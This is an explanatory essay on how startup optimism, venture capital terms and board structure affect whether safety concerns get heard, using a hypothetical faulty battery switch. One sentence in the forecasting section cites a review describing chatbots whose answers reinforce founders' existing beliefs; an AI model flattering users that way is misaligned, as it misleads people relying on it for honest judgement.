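# How startup optimism culture shapes the way risk concerns get heard

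## Startups, venture capital and what it means for a risk concern to be heard

A startup is a young company built to grow fast, usually with outside investment and before it makes a profit. About 60 percent of startups survive to age three and roughly 35 percent to age ten, according to figures that Pollman (2019) cites in *Startup Governance*, a law review article on who holds power in such companies. People who join a startup at those odds usually expect to beat them, and starting a company probably requires some of that hope. Optimism culture goes beyond individual hope to a set of shared norms that reward people for expecting success and penalize them for voicing doubt.

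The worry about optimism culture is that it shuts out risk concerns along with ordinary pessimism. A risk concern is a claim by someone with relevant knowledge that a product or practice could cause serious harm. An engineer who warns that a battery may catch fire is raising a risk concern, but one who predicts poor sales is not. Colleagues who prize confidence may treat both as pessimism. How the engineer who warns about the battery fares also depends on who owns the company, who can overrule whom, and what each of them would lose financially if the launch slipped.

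### Rounds, shares and options

Founders rarely have enough money to bring a new product to market, and banks seldom lend to a company with no track record and few assets. So founders sell shares, at first to friends, family and wealthy individuals, then to venture capital firms. These firms spread their investments across many startups, expecting a few very large successes to pay for the failures. They often mind a single loss less than missing a huge winner, according to Pollman's CLS Blue Sky Blog post *Dynamic Views of Startup Governance and Failure* (2025). The firms invest money from pension funds, endowments and others through funds that typically run for ten years, and they need cash to return to those investors at the end. They get it when a startup "exits", by selling itself to a larger company or by listing on a stock exchange. In the United States in 2017, 750 venture-backed startups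 ended in a sale and 59 in a listing.

A startup usually raises money every twelve to twenty-four months, first in a seed round, then in Series A, Series B and so on. Each round creates new shares, so existing shareholders own a smaller percentage of the company. Suppose investors pay $5 million for a fifth of a company, which values the whole at $25 million. Founders who held 70 percent now hold 56 percent. According to Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026* (2026), which draws on the share records that startups keep with Carta, the median founding team owns about 56 percent after the seed round and 36 percent after Series A. By Series C, the share set aside for employees, at 16.8 percent, slightly exceeds the founders' 16.1 percent. If the next investors value the company at less than $25 million, they get a bigger share for the same money, so existing shareholders have reason to dread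 a lower valuation.

Investors usually hold preferred stock, which comes with a liquidation preference, the right to get their money back before founders and employees receive anything. If the $25 million company later sells for $5 million, the investors can take the full $5 million.

Employees mostly hold options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price the company fixes on the day of the grant. Startups short of cash for salaries offer options instead, and the options vest, meaning employees earn them by staying, commonly over four years. If the share price never rises above the fixed price, the options are worthless. Employees can also lose them by leaving. Suppose an engineer has 10,000 options at $2 each, half of them vested. If she resigns, she loses the unvested half and typically has ninety days to pay $10,000, plus any tax, or lose the vested half as well. Some companies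 give employees longer (Pinterest extended the window to seven years and Quora to ten), but at most startups, resigning in protest has a financial cost.

### Who sits on the board

The board of directors hires and fires the chief executive and approves large budgets, new share issues and the sale of the company. Ewens and Malenko (2025), in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, traced the boards of 7,780 American startups that raised money between 2002 and 2017. After the first financing, founders and other executives held a majority of seats in 47 percent of firms. After the second, 36 percent of firms had shared control, in which neither executives nor investors have a majority and independent directors break the tie. The median board then had two executives, two investors and one independent. By the fourth financing, investors controlled 62 percent of boards.

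Within those averages, board control shifted toward founders over time. Among startups that first raised money in 2003, investors controlled 60 percent of boards after the second round, compared with about 25 percent for startups that first raised money in 2013. Founder control means that founders have enough board seats or votes to overrule investors and avoid removal. Ewens and Malenko link the change to the growing supply of capital, which lets founders bargain harder. In a summary for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), they mention the extreme case of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which raised billions of dollars while its founder and chief executive was its only director.

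It is unclear who on such a board is responsible for looking for danger. The independent directors in Ewens and Malenko's data seem to serve mainly as mediators between founders and investors, and later as advisers. Pollman argues that boards of very young startups spend little on compliance, which is sensible while nobody knows whether the product will work. Later, directors still have reasons to put growth first, because a rising valuation makes it easier to raise the next round and keeps employees' options worth something. Investors also depend on founders to let them into future deals. Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark, said of investors who confront management: "if you get a reputation like that you won't win the next deal."

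However, directors have a legal duty to set up systems that bring misconduct to light, and they have a selfish reason to do so because a scandal could wreck the exit. Pollman avoids saying that investors routinely fail as monitors. The public usually learns about board failures through leaks and legal action, so nobody knows how common they are.

### One concern in five steps

Suppose the engineer with the stock options works at a startup that makes batteries for electric bicycles. She tests the switch that should cut the power when a battery overheats, and finds that it fails one time in ten. The launch is six weeks away, and the company will need another round of funding soon after.

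She first has to see the failures as a danger, when a colleague who expects the switch to work might call them noise. The quality of her evidence matters a great deal. Two failures in twenty trials are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 1 and 32 percent, while twenty failures in two hundred narrow the range to roughly 6 to 15 percent. Whether she has time for two hundred trials depends on the launch schedule. Miceli and Near (1985), in *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, surveyed nearly 8,600 employees of fifteen organisations and found that people who had observed wrongdoing were more likely to report it when the evidence was convincing and the wrong was serious.

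Next, she either voices her concern or stays silent, which here means holding it back. Speaking up about a danger is harder than offering an idea. In *Voice Echoes*, a review of what happens after employees speak up, Nieberle and Fladerer (2025) distinguish suggestions for improvement from warnings about harm. They note that warnings may carry more risk, since listeners can become defensive and miss the good intention.

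Suppose she tells the head of hardware. He can judge the concern by reading her data, repeating the test or asking someone who knows switches better than he does. He can also dismiss it by remarking that she has never really believed in the product and leaving it there. Dismissal means rejecting a concern without judging its evidence, often by faulting the person who raised it.

The fourth step is a decision, which may fall to someone other than the person who judged the concern. The chief executive might fix the switch, delay the launch, accept the risk or reject the concern. If the head of hardware deletes the failed trials from the report she receives, that is concealment, which means keeping a concern or its evidence from people who would act on it. The engineer may also face retaliation, which is punishment for raising the concern.

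If the answer is no, or no answer comes, the engineer can accept that, resign, or go outside to a regulator or a journalist. Whistleblowing is reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the company. Some writers use the word only for outside reports, but Near and Miceli (1985), in *Organizational Dissidence*, include inside ones, partly because both challenge managers' authority. A regulator who receives a report has to judge the concern afresh and decide what to do. Going outside can work when boards have failed to address a problem. Pollman points out that employees prompted the investigations at the ride-hailing company Uber and the blood-testing company Theranos.

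In Near and Miceli's own model, an observer decides whether something is wrong and whether to report it, and the organisation decides whether to stop the practice and whether to punish the reporter. The version above makes judging a separate step because managers can decide without weighing the evidence.

### Heard is not the same as obeyed

A concern is heard when someone able to act on it judges it on its evidence and the person who raised it gets a reasoned answer, which may be no. A polite meeting with a manager who has no say over the launch does not meet this definition, and neither does a false assurance that the concern was investigated.

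Suppose the head of hardware inspects the test rig, finds a loose temperature probe and fixes it. He runs two hundred new trials, sees no failures and shows the engineer the results, and the launch goes ahead. She has been heard, and he was right to reject her concern. She may still have doubts, since zero failures in two hundred trials cannot rule out a true failure rate of about 1.5 percent, but any remaining disagreement is about the evidence.

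A company can also do what an engineer asks without hearing her concern. The chief executive might postpone the launch purely to keep a valued engineer from resigning, without opening the file. Customers may be safer as a result, but a colleague who is easier to replace would not get a postponement with the same data.

This distinction complicates research. Nieberle and Fladerer criticise the usual questionnaires on how managers "endorse" what employees say, because the items mix whether the manager finds a comment valuable with whether the manager will implement it. Their suggested replacement asks only about implementation, which is clearer but measures whether managers do what employees say. On either kind of scale, the loose probe case would probably count as a failure to endorse, even though the head of hardware did everything right.

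Near and Miceli allow that managers may legitimately ignore a charge they believe is frivolous or invalid. But a charge meets the definition of "heard" only if someone has looked into it, whatever managers believe about it.

### The argument in five premises

The case that optimism culture keeps people in startups from hearing risk concerns, and that this matters for artificial intelligence, runs as follows.

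1. Startups select and reward people who expect success.
2. Such people give bad news too little weight.
3. Speaking up is costly and seems futile, so many employees stay silent.
4. Managers dismiss those who do speak, or conceal their evidence, more often than the evidence deserves.
5. AI companies share these features, so their staff under-report risks and their leaders under-fund safety work.

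In any hierarchy, employees might stay silent about risks and managers might dismiss those who speak up. Hospitals and government departments have whistleblowers too, though they have no venture investors. If startups hear concerns about as well as older organisations of similar size, then optimism culture is not the cause of the problem, even if every story about a startup ignoring a concern is true.

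Startups plausibly select for optimists, since stock options appeal most to people who think the share price will rise. This explanation would be doubtful if founders and early hires were no more optimistic than people in similar jobs at established firms, or if investors backed founders who volunteer bad news as readily as those who hide it. Some of the confidence may also be a performance for investors, in which case startups reward people more for appearing confident than for being confident.

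A founder who sees a one-in-ten chance of a hundredfold payoff can sensibly carry on after a terrible month, so persistence alone does not show that optimists underweight bad news. Forecasts that stay above the outcomes after the results are in would be evidence that they do. If optimists revise their forecasts as much as other people do on the same news, the second premise fails.

Employees may keep quiet more because they expect reporting to be futile than because they fear retaliation. Near and Miceli report a 1981 survey of American federal employees in which about 80 percent named the prospect of getting something done as one of their two main motives for reporting, while about 40 percent named protection from retaliation. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) likewise points to evidence that apathy may be the more common reason for silence. Share ownership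 could add a financial motive. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that companies gave ordinary staff more stock options during periods when they were misreporting their finances, and that the misreporting companies that gave more were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations. In a published discussion of the article, Sloan called this evidence "largely circumstantial". Options could equally give employees a reason to report a danger, because a recall would ruin the options' value. Small size may also help, since an engineer in a company of twelve can speak directly to the founder. The third premise would be weakened if startup employees who see a danger report it as often as employees elsewhere, or if those who kept quiet had judged the danger to be minor.

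Famous cases are poor evidence that managers dismiss or conceal too much. Theranos and OceanGate, whose submersible imploded in 2023, are famous because the people who warned about them were right, while mistaken warnings rarely become famous. A fair test needs all the concerns that employees raised over some period, including the mistaken ones, and a record of what managers did with each. If such records showed that managers mostly gave reasons when they rejected concerns, and that later events mostly supported those reasons, the fourth premise would be false however bad the famous cases were.

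Applying this argument to AI companies requires separate evidence. A frontier AI company is one that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, and some of these belong to large, old corporations that are not meaningfully startups. Carta's figures do suggest that founders of AI startups have strong bargaining power, since the median AI founding team keeps 27.3 percent after Series B, compared with 21.8 percent elsewhere, though a bigger stake does not by itself give founders control. Some AI companies also recruit people because they worry about the technology, which might make their staff quicker to speak up than those of a typical startup. The last premise also combines two claims, and one could be true without the other. Staff might report risks freely while leaders still provide too little safety investment, meaning the money, staff, computing power and time that go into finding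 and reducing harm from a product. A critic who calls that investment too low also has to say how much would be enough.

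## Optimism as a trait, a biased forecast and a performance

Startups may well select for optimists, and optimists may well underweight bad news, but testing either claim requires defining "optimist." The word can mean someone who expects good things in general, rates one venture's odds too high, is too sure of their estimates, or sounds more confident than they are. A founder can fit one description and not the others, and the engineer with the faulty battery switch would face a different problem with each kind of founder.

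### A founder who gives her company a 10 percent chance

Suppose the battery company's chief executive is also its founder. She privately gives the company a 10 percent chance of success but tells her staff that it cannot fail.

Performed optimism means showing investors, staff or customers more confidence than one has. She is knowingly showing the staff far more confidence than she has.

A founder is overoptimistic if her private estimate of her chance of success is higher than outcomes justify. Even an estimate of 10 percent, which sounds gloomy, could be too high. It is accurate if one in ten companies like hers succeeds, but five times too high if only one in fifty does. Her own company's fate can't settle the question, because a 10 percent forecast is compatible with both success and failure. Researchers would need a hundred founders who all said 10 percent, and would have to check whether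 about ten of them succeeded.

Overprecision is being too certain of one's own estimate. Espitia (2026), in *Confidence and Organizations*, distinguishes it from overestimating one's own abilities and from wrongly believing that one is better than others. To find out whether the founder is overprecise, someone would have to ask her for ranges. If she gives an 80 percent range for revenue every month for a year, nine or ten of the twelve results should fall inside. If only five do, her ranges are too narrow. A pessimist can be overprecise too, for example by being certain the company will fail.

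Dispositional optimism is a lasting tendency to expect good outcomes, in health and friendships as much as in business. The 10 percent figure is little evidence of this trait, because a cheerful person in a terrible market might give a lower estimate than a gloomy person in a good one.

The engineer may find this founder easy to talk to in private, because the founder already thinks about failure. But a warning that spread among the staff would contradict the performance, so the founder has a reason to keep it quiet. A founder who sincerely believed the company could not fail would have less to hide, but might see no point in reading the test data. Either founder's estimate may have nothing to do with fires, and the 10 percent may come entirely from worries about the next funding round.

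### Who starts companies

There is fairly good evidence that founders are more optimistic by disposition than other people. *Optimism and Entrepreneurship* (Kappes and Sharot, 2015), a review for the British charity Nesta, cites a survey in which 6,000 American entrepreneurs were more likely to be optimists than people of similar age, wealth and education. It also describes a study that used a British household panel, which interviews the same people repeatedly. People who later started a business were already more optimistic than those who did not, and they became even more optimistic after starting.

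So optimists become founders, and founding a business also seems to make people more optimistic. Most of these businesses were not startups in the sense used here, and the findings concern owners, so they don't show whether an engineer who joins as the twentieth employee is more optimistic than her former colleagues at a large manufacturer.

### Eight chances in ten

For *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) surveyed members of the National Federation of Independent Business, an American association, in the spring of 1985. They analysed answers from 2,994 people who had become owners in 1984 or 1985. The median owner had been in business for a year. Owners rated the odds of their own business succeeding, from 0 to 10 chances in 10, and then the odds for "any business like yours".

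| Rating | Own business | Any business like it |
|---|---|---|
| Average, out of 10 | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| 7 or better | 81% of owners | 39% of owners |
| 10 out of 10 | 33% of owners | 11% of owners |

Cooper and colleagues compared these ratings with earlier studies of survival, which suggested that 34 to 50 percent of businesses closed or changed hands within two years and 50 to 71 percent within five. Based on those figures, a realistic owner would have answered 5 at most. However, the comparison is loose because the survival figures come from other firms, and nobody yet knew how the 2,994 would fare. A business sold at a profit would also count as discontinued. The question set no time limit and did not define success.

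The gap between the two columns is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on survival figures. Owners as a group should do about as well as businesses like their own, yet 68 percent gave themselves better odds than their peers and only 5 percent gave themselves worse. The sample left out owners who had already closed, so the respondents may have been unusually strong. But if survival had justified their confidence, owners who had been in business longer should have been more confident than beginners, and they were not. Nine factors that earlier research had linked to success, such as education, experience and starting capital, together explained about 1 percent of the variation in owners' ratings of their own odds.

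Chwolka and Raith want to "debunk the myth of the overconfident entrepreneur" and give more weight to the information entrepreneurs have. Some of Cooper's owners surely knew things about their business that a statistician would miss, but it is hard to see why badly prepared owners would have had as much favourable information of this kind as well prepared ones. Cooper and colleagues favour a different explanation, that people talk up a choice once they have made it. If they are right, some of the overoptimism arose after the owners had decided to start.

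Two-thirds of the sample were shops and service businesses, so the results apply only loosely to venture-backed companies. Kappes and Sharot cite later work that compares forecasts with outcomes, including a study in which 81 percent of entrepreneurs expected their venture to begin operating and 48 percent reached that point.

### Why overoptimism lasts

Business owners might be expected to get better with experience at forecasting something they see as often as monthly revenue. In a preliminary paper, *Why is Entrepreneurial Overconfidence (So) Persistent?*, Yang, Gaulin and Seegert (2022) followed about 1,000 firms in Utah for 13 months. The median firm was seven years old and had two employees besides the founder. Each month the owners reported their revenue, forecast its growth over the next four weeks and gave a range they were 80 percent sure the growth would fall within.

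The median owner in the control group overestimated monthly growth by 5 percentage points, which compounds to almost 80 percent over a year. In firms at least seven years old, the overestimate was still 4 points. The owners were also overprecise, giving ranges that were 21 points too narrow. Managers of large firms can be overprecise too. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which chief financial officers of major corporations gave ranges 27.7 points too narrow. Large firms in another survey did not overestimate growth on average, so overoptimism may distinguish founders from corporate managers better than overprecision does.

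Owners in the control group gave a median answer of zero when asked how far off their last forecast had been. Yang and colleagues therefore showed a second, randomly chosen group its actual error every month, just before the next forecast, but overestimation did not fall. Owners in this second group who overestimated more were also more likely to blame outside events for a shortfall in a month when the typical firm in their industry had beaten its forecast. The control group showed no such link. Misplaced blame is a plausible explanation for why the feedback did not reduce overestimation, but the evidence rests on few cases, because only about 3 percent of the control group's answers met this strict test of it.

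A third group got the reminders plus an exercise in which owners wrote down a theory of what would make the business grow, planned a test of it and reported back a month later. Access to the exercise raised overestimation by about 2.3 points, an effect that faded over the year. Yang and colleagues suspect the cause was the opening question, which asked for a belief that went against conventional wisdom in the industry. Owners who put more effort into testing relative to theorising, measured by the length of their typed answers, did improve. An increase of one standard deviation in this relative effort was associated with a 2.25-point drop in overestimation, against a typical error of 3.8, but also with ranges that were 3.3 points narrower. This result is less secure than the comparison between groups, because the exercise was assigned at random but owners chose which part to spend their time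 on.

If the pattern carries over to safety, the battery company would do better to test the switch two hundred times than to remind the founder of the last recall. It should also expect her to be overconfident about the rest of the battery afterwards. Discussing the battery with a chatbot might not help much. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review, describes a loop in which founders' beliefs shape their prompts and the answers reinforce those beliefs.

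### Losing a competition and hearing a warning

Amore, Garofalo and Martin-Sanchez (2021), in *Failing to Learn from Failure*, come closest to testing whether optimists underweight bad news. They measured the dispositional optimism of 205 Spanish entrepreneurs in a laboratory and asked each one how likely they were to win a coming competition. After learning that they had lost a competition, the more optimistic entrepreneurs were less likely to lower their expectations, and lowered them by less.

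This alone does not prove bias, because a person with good reason to be confident should change their forecast less after the same news. Suppose strong players win 80 percent of the time and weak players 20 percent. Someone who is 75 percent sure of being strong should expect to win 65 percent of the time, and after one loss should lower that to about 46 percent. Someone who is 95 percent sure should go only from 77 to about 70 percent. Both reason correctly from their starting beliefs, but the second person would be biased if they had no grounds for being 95 percent sure, and dispositional optimism is not a good ground.

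The researchers also had survey and accounting data on each participant's company. *Optimists Are the Salt of the Earth*, Todesco's article for Bocconi University, reports that optimists' firms spent more on research and development but were worse at turning that spending into patents and new products or processes. Entrepreneurs who lowered their expectations after bad news got more from their spending. Amore's explanation is that optimists fund too many projects, whatever their potential. The firm data are correlations, and diminishing returns might produce part of the pattern, since a company that funds its ten best ideas will usually get less per euro than one that funds only its best three. But the two halves of the study point the same way, and together they give decent support to the second premise as it applies to founders' own prospects.

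The loser of a competition cannot dispute the result, whereas the head of hardware can always respond to a safety warning by asking whether two failures in twenty trials were noise. If optimists discount a clear defeat, they should discount a colleague's claim even more easily. But a founder may be less defensive about a supplier's faulty switch than about losing, because the switch does not reflect on her ability. An entrepreneur who overrates her chances also bears the loss herself, while a battery fire can hurt customers who had no part in the forecast. The experiment cannot show whether founders take more or less care when other people would be hurt.

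Inventors who ask for expert advice are a slightly closer case, because their bad news comes as someone else's opinion. In *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, 29 percent of independent inventors kept spending money and 51 percent kept spending time after reliable advice to stop. Optimists spent 166 percent more than pessimists after that advice, but inventors' overconfidence in their own judgement made no difference. Adomdza's thesis, *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, also found an effect for optimism and none for overconfidence among inventors who had consulted a Canadian evaluation agency. Adomdza also worked on the article, so the two findings are not really independent. In both, the experts were warning that an invention would not be profitable, which again is a warning about the inventor's own money.

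Discouragement can also backfire. AlphaGalileo's press release *Want Entrepreneurs to Work Harder?* reports that founders who had heard they would fail worked harder than those who had heard only praise or nothing. The extra effort is admirable when the doubters are wrong about the market, but a founder who is used to proving people wrong may treat an engineer's data as one more doubt to disprove.

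### Confidence as a performance

None of this evidence concerns the gap between what founders believe and what they show. In *Persuading Investors*, Hu and Ma (2025) studied what founders show, using machine learning to score facial expression, tone of voice and word choice in videos of startup pitches. Passionate, warm pitches were more likely to win funding. An above-average score raised the likelihood of investment by 35 percent, according to a summary on VoxEU. Among funded companies, those with more positive pitches later did worse on employment, further fundraising and survival. In an experiment, they found that delivery influenced investors mainly by giving them inaccurate beliefs.

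The videos cannot show whether a founder's optimism is sincere or performed. They do show that a founder with private doubts has a financial reason to hide them, and that investors who reward warmth do not find better companies by doing so.

### The case for optimism

Most startups do not survive ten years, and Kappes and Sharot report that the average entrepreneur, after a decade in business, earns 35 percent less than she would have otherwise. Someone who applied those figures to herself might well keep her job. The main argument for tolerating overoptimism is that without it few ventures would start, and society would lose the products of those that succeed. The argument is reasonable, but fewer launches would not always be a loss. Their review cites an estimate that roughly six times more businesses enter the market than the economy can support. Kappes and Sharot think optimism helps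 people find ideas, launch and persist, but harms their planning.

Whether overconfident founders do worse is also less clear than the forecasting errors suggest. *Entrepreneurial overconfidence and firm survival* (2017) covers American ventures founded in 2004 and counts founders as overconfident if they claimed a competitive advantage while their firm's return on assets was below the industry median. Those firms were less likely to fail than the others. Some of these founders may have been right about an advantage that had not yet shown up in their returns. A firm can also survive without doing well. Yang and colleagues argue that overconfident owners stay in business partly by working too much. The median owner in Utah valued an extra hour of work at $3 of profit, but after correcting for overconfidence and the value of the owner's time, Yang and colleagues put it at a loss of $70.

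Other results are just as mixed. *The Power of (Non) Positive Thinking* (2015) reports that optimists earn less than realists among the self-employed but more among employees. *Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained* (2022), which pools 199 studies of chief executives, contradicts the usual belief that their overconfidence harms performance. *Overconfidence and entrepreneurship* (Kraft, Guenther and colleagues, 2022) pools 62 studies and finds that the effects of overprecision, overestimation and overplacement vary across the phases of a venture.

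A company might even want an overprecise employee. In Espitia's model, an employee knows something the boss does not and acts on it too timidly. For instance, a manager who hates giving bad ratings will rate a weak performer too generously. An overprecise manager reads more into the signs of weak performance, which offsets the reluctance. By the same logic, an overprecise safety engineer would be quicker to give a warning after two failures in twenty trials, so overprecision does not always work against warnings.

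The most developed defence of overoptimism is a model by Howes, Urgun and Whitmeyer (2026), in *Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)*. Each entrepreneur searches for a good version of her product, pays for every day of searching, and can always go back to her best version so far. The current version's quality stays the same on average, but each entrepreneur believes hers is improving. She quits when it falls too far below her best. More optimistic entrepreneurs tolerate a bigger fall, so they search longer and find better versions, and the gains are largest for those who end up near the top.

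This example applies the formula for that tolerance but ignores the model's extra reward for outranking other entrepreneurs. Suppose a year of searching costs $1 million and a project's value typically moves up or down by $1 million in a year. A realist quits once the project falls $500,000 below its highest value. On average, she spends $250,000 and ends up with a discovery worth $500,000. An optimist who believes the project gains $800,000 a year holds on until it has fallen about $1 million. On average, she spends about $1 million and ends up with a discovery worth $1 million. She roughly breaks even, so society comes out ahead only if the discovery is worth more to other people than to her.

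Deck and Bregu (2025), in *The Discouraging Effect of Overconfidence*, argue that overconfidence does not always prolong the search. In their model, people who overestimate their ability may take a failure as a sign that the task is impossible and stop too soon. Their laboratory experiment generally supported this.

Even if overoptimists do persist, the benefits in Howes and colleagues' model depend on the consequences of a setback. In the model, the searcher loses only time and money, and a longer search can never injure anyone. The founder of the battery company can make the same gamble with her own savings, and her investors can join her knowing the odds. But her staff and customers don't know the odds, because the staff have heard that the company cannot fail and the customers have not heard about the switch.

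## Why venture investors favour large risks

Like overoptimism, the way startups raise money can lead a founder to take a large risk, even when she judges her odds correctly. A venture capital firm can profit from risks that would be reckless for someone with a single company. The kind of shares it buys also makes those risks more attractive to the founder.

### A few companies pay for the rest

Venture capital returns are very uneven. *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) cites figures from Chris Dixon, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, on the funds one large institution invested in. About 6 percent of the investments produced about 60 percent of the returns. If the investments were all the same size, the average return on those few was more than twenty times the average return on the rest. The most successful funds also had more money-losing investments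 than other funds did.

A fund can lose only what it invests in a company, but a success can return many times that amount. If a fund puts equal amounts into twenty startups, and nineteen fail while one returns sixty times the investment, the fund triples its money. Dixon's colleague Scott Kupor concludes that "you can't de-risk your way to a winning venture fund." Broughman and Wansley also cite a study that compared funds' returns with the predictions of a standard pricing model. The 25 percent of funds with the most company-specific risk beat the prediction by 2.55 percent per quarter, while the 25 percent with the least fell short by 1.6 percent. Part of that gap may arise because owning one giant winner makes a fund look both risky and successful.

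Fund managers have a further reason to like risk. They typically charge 2 percent of the fund's money each year and keep 20 percent of any profit, but they pay nothing towards a loss.

### A cautious plan and a gamble

Suppose the battery company needs $40 million, and a venture fund offers it in exchange for half the shares, leaving the founder with the other half. She has two plans. The cautious one is to fix the switch and supply a single bicycle maker, which gives a 50 percent chance of selling the company for $100 million. The gamble is to launch in six weeks and expand everywhere at once, which gives a 5 percent chance of selling it for $2 billion. If the plan she chooses fails, the company is worth nothing.

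The expected value of a plan is its average result over many repetitions, which is $50 million for the cautious plan and $100 million for the gamble. But the founder has only one company, so if she gambles she has a 95 percent chance of ending up with nothing. If a fund backs thirty such gambles, the chance that they all fail is 0.95^30, or about 21 percent, so it has about a 79 percent chance of at least one success. This assumes that the companies succeed or fail independently. If all thirty sold batteries to the same market and that market collapsed, the fund would be almost as exposed as the founder.

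Now suppose the fund buys participating preferred stock. When someone buys the company, the fund first takes back its $40 million and then takes half of what is left.

| | Cautious plan | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 50% | 5% |
| Sale price after success | $100m | $2,000m |
| Fund receives | $70m | $1,020m |
| Founder receives | $30m | $980m |
| Fund's average, on $40m invested | $35m | $51m |
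| Founder's average | $15m | $49m |

On average, the fund loses money on a cautious plan and makes money on a gamble. Thirty gambles cost $1.2 billion, slightly more than one success returns, so the fund needs at least two successes to make a profit, and its chance of getting them is about 45 percent. With thirty cautious plans, it would need at least eighteen successes, and its chance would be about 18 percent.

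The founder's shares now resemble a stock option, because she gets nothing from a sale below $40 million and half of every dollar above it. If the fund had bought ordinary shares like hers, she would receive $50 million from a successful cautious plan and $1 billion from a successful gamble. The preference reduces the first payout by 40 percent and the second by only 2 percent.

### What moves the founder

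The founder may still prefer caution. Broughman and Wansley assume that a founder's satisfaction rises with the square root of her money, so that $4 million is only twice as good as $1 million. Under that rule, the cautious plan's 50 percent chance of $30 million is worth as much to her as a certain $7.5 million, and the risky plan's 5 percent chance of $980 million is worth as much as a certain $2.45 million. With ordinary shares, the figures would be $12.5 million and $2.5 million, so the liquidation preference roughly halves the cautious plan's advantage but doesn't remove it.

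The fund can persuade her to take the gamble by offering to buy $2 million of her shares now if she does. At a fair price, she gives up $40 million of the $980 million she would get from success and has $2 million whatever happens. The gamble is then worth about $8.3 million to her, which is more than the cautious plan. The fund loses nothing on average, because the shares are worth $2 million to an investor who can spread the risk. The offer has to depend on her choosing the gamble. If the fund would also buy $2 million of her shares under the cautious plan, that plan would be worth about $11 million to her and she would stick with it.

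She might also gamble without any side benefit if she overrates the gamble's odds. If she thinks it has a 9 percent chance, it looks better to her than the cautious plan. With ordinary shares she would have to think the chance was above 11 percent, so the preference lets a smaller mistake change her decision. Overrating both plans in the same proportion would not have this effect. A founder who raises her estimate for the gamble from 5 to 9 percent and for the cautious plan from 50 to 90 percent still prefers the cautious plan.

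The example so far counts only the payoffs to the fund and the founder. Suppose the hurried launch also carries a 20 percent chance of fires that do $300 million of damage to customers and their neighbours, an expected harm of $60 million. The launch's combined value to everyone falls from $100 million to $40 million, below the cautious plan's $50 million, but the fund's and founder's payoffs stay the same. A court could order the company to pay for the damage, but a company whose launch has just failed has little money, and its shareholders normally lose no more than they invested.

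The conclusion depends on the size of the harm. If the expected harm is below $50 million, society still does better with the gamble, and a complete account would also add whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay. The engineer's test results are evidence about the expected harm, which is the only number in the example that neither the fund nor the founder has a financial reason to find out.

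### Monitors or risk-seekers

For about thirty years, most scholars of venture capital described investors as monitors. William Sahlman, an economist, set out the idea in 1990, and Ronald Gilson brought it into legal scholarship in 2003. On their account, investors know less about a startup than its founders do, so they may back the wrong companies. Once funded, founders may also slack off or spend the money on themselves. Investors respond by rewarding founders in shares, investing in stages, buying preferred stock and taking board seats, from which they can replace a founder who does badly.

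Sahlman argues that preferred stock helps investors choose founders, because only those confident of a big success will accept terms that leave them so little after a small one. But an overoptimistic founder would accept these terms as readily as a well-informed one. Sahlman and Gilson also noticed that founders with option-like shares might take too much risk, and they expected investors on the board to restrain them.

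Broughman and Wansley think founders are the cautious side, because they have most of their money and their career in one company, and investors have to talk them into risk. A contract cannot specify in advance which bold decisions a founder should take, so in their "risk-seeking model" the two sides strike an unwritten bargain. The founder pursues a high-risk strategy, and the investors let her sell some shares early, keep her in charge if the company struggles, tolerate her spending some company money on herself, and arrange a new job or a face-saving sale if the company fails. Founders can't enforce these promises, so investors need a reputation for being "founder-friendly".

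In one published example, a startup needs $20 million over two rounds. A low-risk strategy makes the company worth $33 million on average, and a high-risk strategy makes it worth $50 million. The founder prefers low risk when investors hold ordinary shares, but high risk when they hold participating preferred stock. With that stock, investors take the first $20 million, and three of the four possible results of the low-risk strategy are worth $25 million or less.

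The founder then chooses between two kinds of investor. A monitor would replace her if things went badly, which adds $1.25 million to the company's average value under the high-risk strategy. A founder-friendly investor would let her keep her job, which she values for its own sake. After allowing for her dislike of risk, the monitor's offer is worth $14.70 million to her and the founder-friendly one $14.74 million. If the founder-friendly investor also agrees to buy $2 million of her shares when the first stage goes well, its offer is worth $17.20 million to her. Broughman and Wansley chose the numbers to make the first two offers close, so the example shows that a sensible founder can turn down useful monitoring, but not how often founders do.

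The best-known high-risk strategy is "blitzscaling", a term from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the venture firm Greylock. Hoffman advises founders who need to grow fast to hire with less scrutiny, launch products that embarrass them and "let fires burn", which means leaving problems alone until they threaten the company's survival. At Zenefits, a startup that sold insurance, managers let salespeople work without licences until regulators in Washington state investigated.

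A founder who followed this advice would rank the faulty switch by how soon it could put the company out of business. If the first fires were likely to start after the next funding round, the switch would rank below almost everything else. Hoffman does say that a product should not leave its makers "ashamed or indicted", and he accepts that synthetic biology needs tighter risk management than software. He would probably not tell a battery company to ignore actual fires. But founders who get used to postponing every problem that is not urgent can carry that habit over to products it does not suit.

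### How well the premises hold

The uneven returns are the best-established part of the model, and supporters of the monitor view accept them too. The claim that founders are more cautious than investors is harder to establish, because most business owners rate their own odds of success above those of similar businesses, and a founder who is sure of winning needs no persuading to take large risks. Broughman and Wansley reply that investors who backed only such founders would miss many good companies, and that most startups have more than one founder, at least one of whom may be cautious.

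Early share sales suggest that some founders are cautious, since a founder who was certain of a fortune would hold on to her shares. A partner at a Silicon Valley law firm estimated in 2021 that half of first and second venture rounds included a sale of founders' shares. Founders may also sell because they know the price is too high. The motive matters to an engineer raising a risk concern, because a cautious founder whose investors are pressing for a launch might be glad of a reason to slow down.

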